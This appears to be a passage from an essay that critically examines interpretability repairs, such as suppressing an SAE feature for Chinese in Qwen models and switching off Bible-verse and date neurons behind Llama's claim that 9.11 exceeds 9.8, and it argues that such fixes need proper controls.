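The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models encountered a language problem similar to Claude's. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduced SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models and described how to use their features in development. In one example, a model mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. The developers ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the faulty reply and found that feature 6,159, which represents Chinese, was highly active. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English.

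This explanation, which the developers call interpretable, comes close to restating the failure, since a model that is writing Chinese will naturally have an active feature for Chinese. What activated the feature remains unknown, whereas the investigation of Claude found a likely cause in the training data. Blocking Chinese characters from the output would also have removed the Chinese text, and the developers show only one example and report no success rate.

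Two other uses of the features are meant as lasting repairs. In one, the developers penalized language-specific features during fine-tuning to reduce language mixing. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, a summary of the work, reports a 50% reduction. Judging how much the features contributed would require comparing this figure with the result of a simpler penalty, such as one on Chinese tokens in English replies.

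Models get stuck in endless repetition too rarely during reinforcement learning for training to discourage it much. The developers therefore steer features related to repetition until the model repeats itself, then use those replies as examples of what to avoid. This could work even if the features have nothing to do with why the model normally gets stuck, because the training needs only realistic examples of the failure. Success would therefore be weak evidence that these features cause the repetition.

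### Bible verses, dates and 9.11

An earlier case is the error with 9.8 and 9.11, which Steinhardt's group investigated using Monitor, an interface that the research organization Transluce released in October 2024. Monitor relies on work by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who trained a language model to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Neurons are the model's own units, unlike the entries in an SAE's dictionary.

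When the model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8, the active neurons included some for Bible verses and some for dates. These may explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. Switching off these neurons led the model to answer correctly.

A reader's comment on Transluce's announcement, *Introducing Transluce*, describes a similar correction. Llama answered zero when asked how many times the letter r appears in "berry". The reader found active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. The reader reported only this one question and no attempt to suppress other neurons.

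The question about 9.8 and 9.11 has only two possible answers, so a control is essential. The right one would suppress the same number of equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions.

Sandoval's results for the same model also raise doubts about the Bible-and-dates explanation. Verse 3:25 comes after 3:4, and March 25 comes after March 4, yet the model correctly answered that 3.4 is bigger than 3.25, even in the layout where it failed on 9.8 and 9.11. Supporters of the explanation could reply that September 11 is a far more familiar date than March 25. Sandoval attributes the error to features for the question-and-answer format, and his transplant also corrected the answer, so there is a successful repair consistent with each explanation.

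Asking Llama whether 213.11 is bigger than 213.8 could help test the date and Bible-verse explanations without examining the model's internals. No month has the number 213, and no book of the Bible has 213 chapters, so if Llama still answers that 213.11 is bigger, neither dates nor verses can be the whole explanation.
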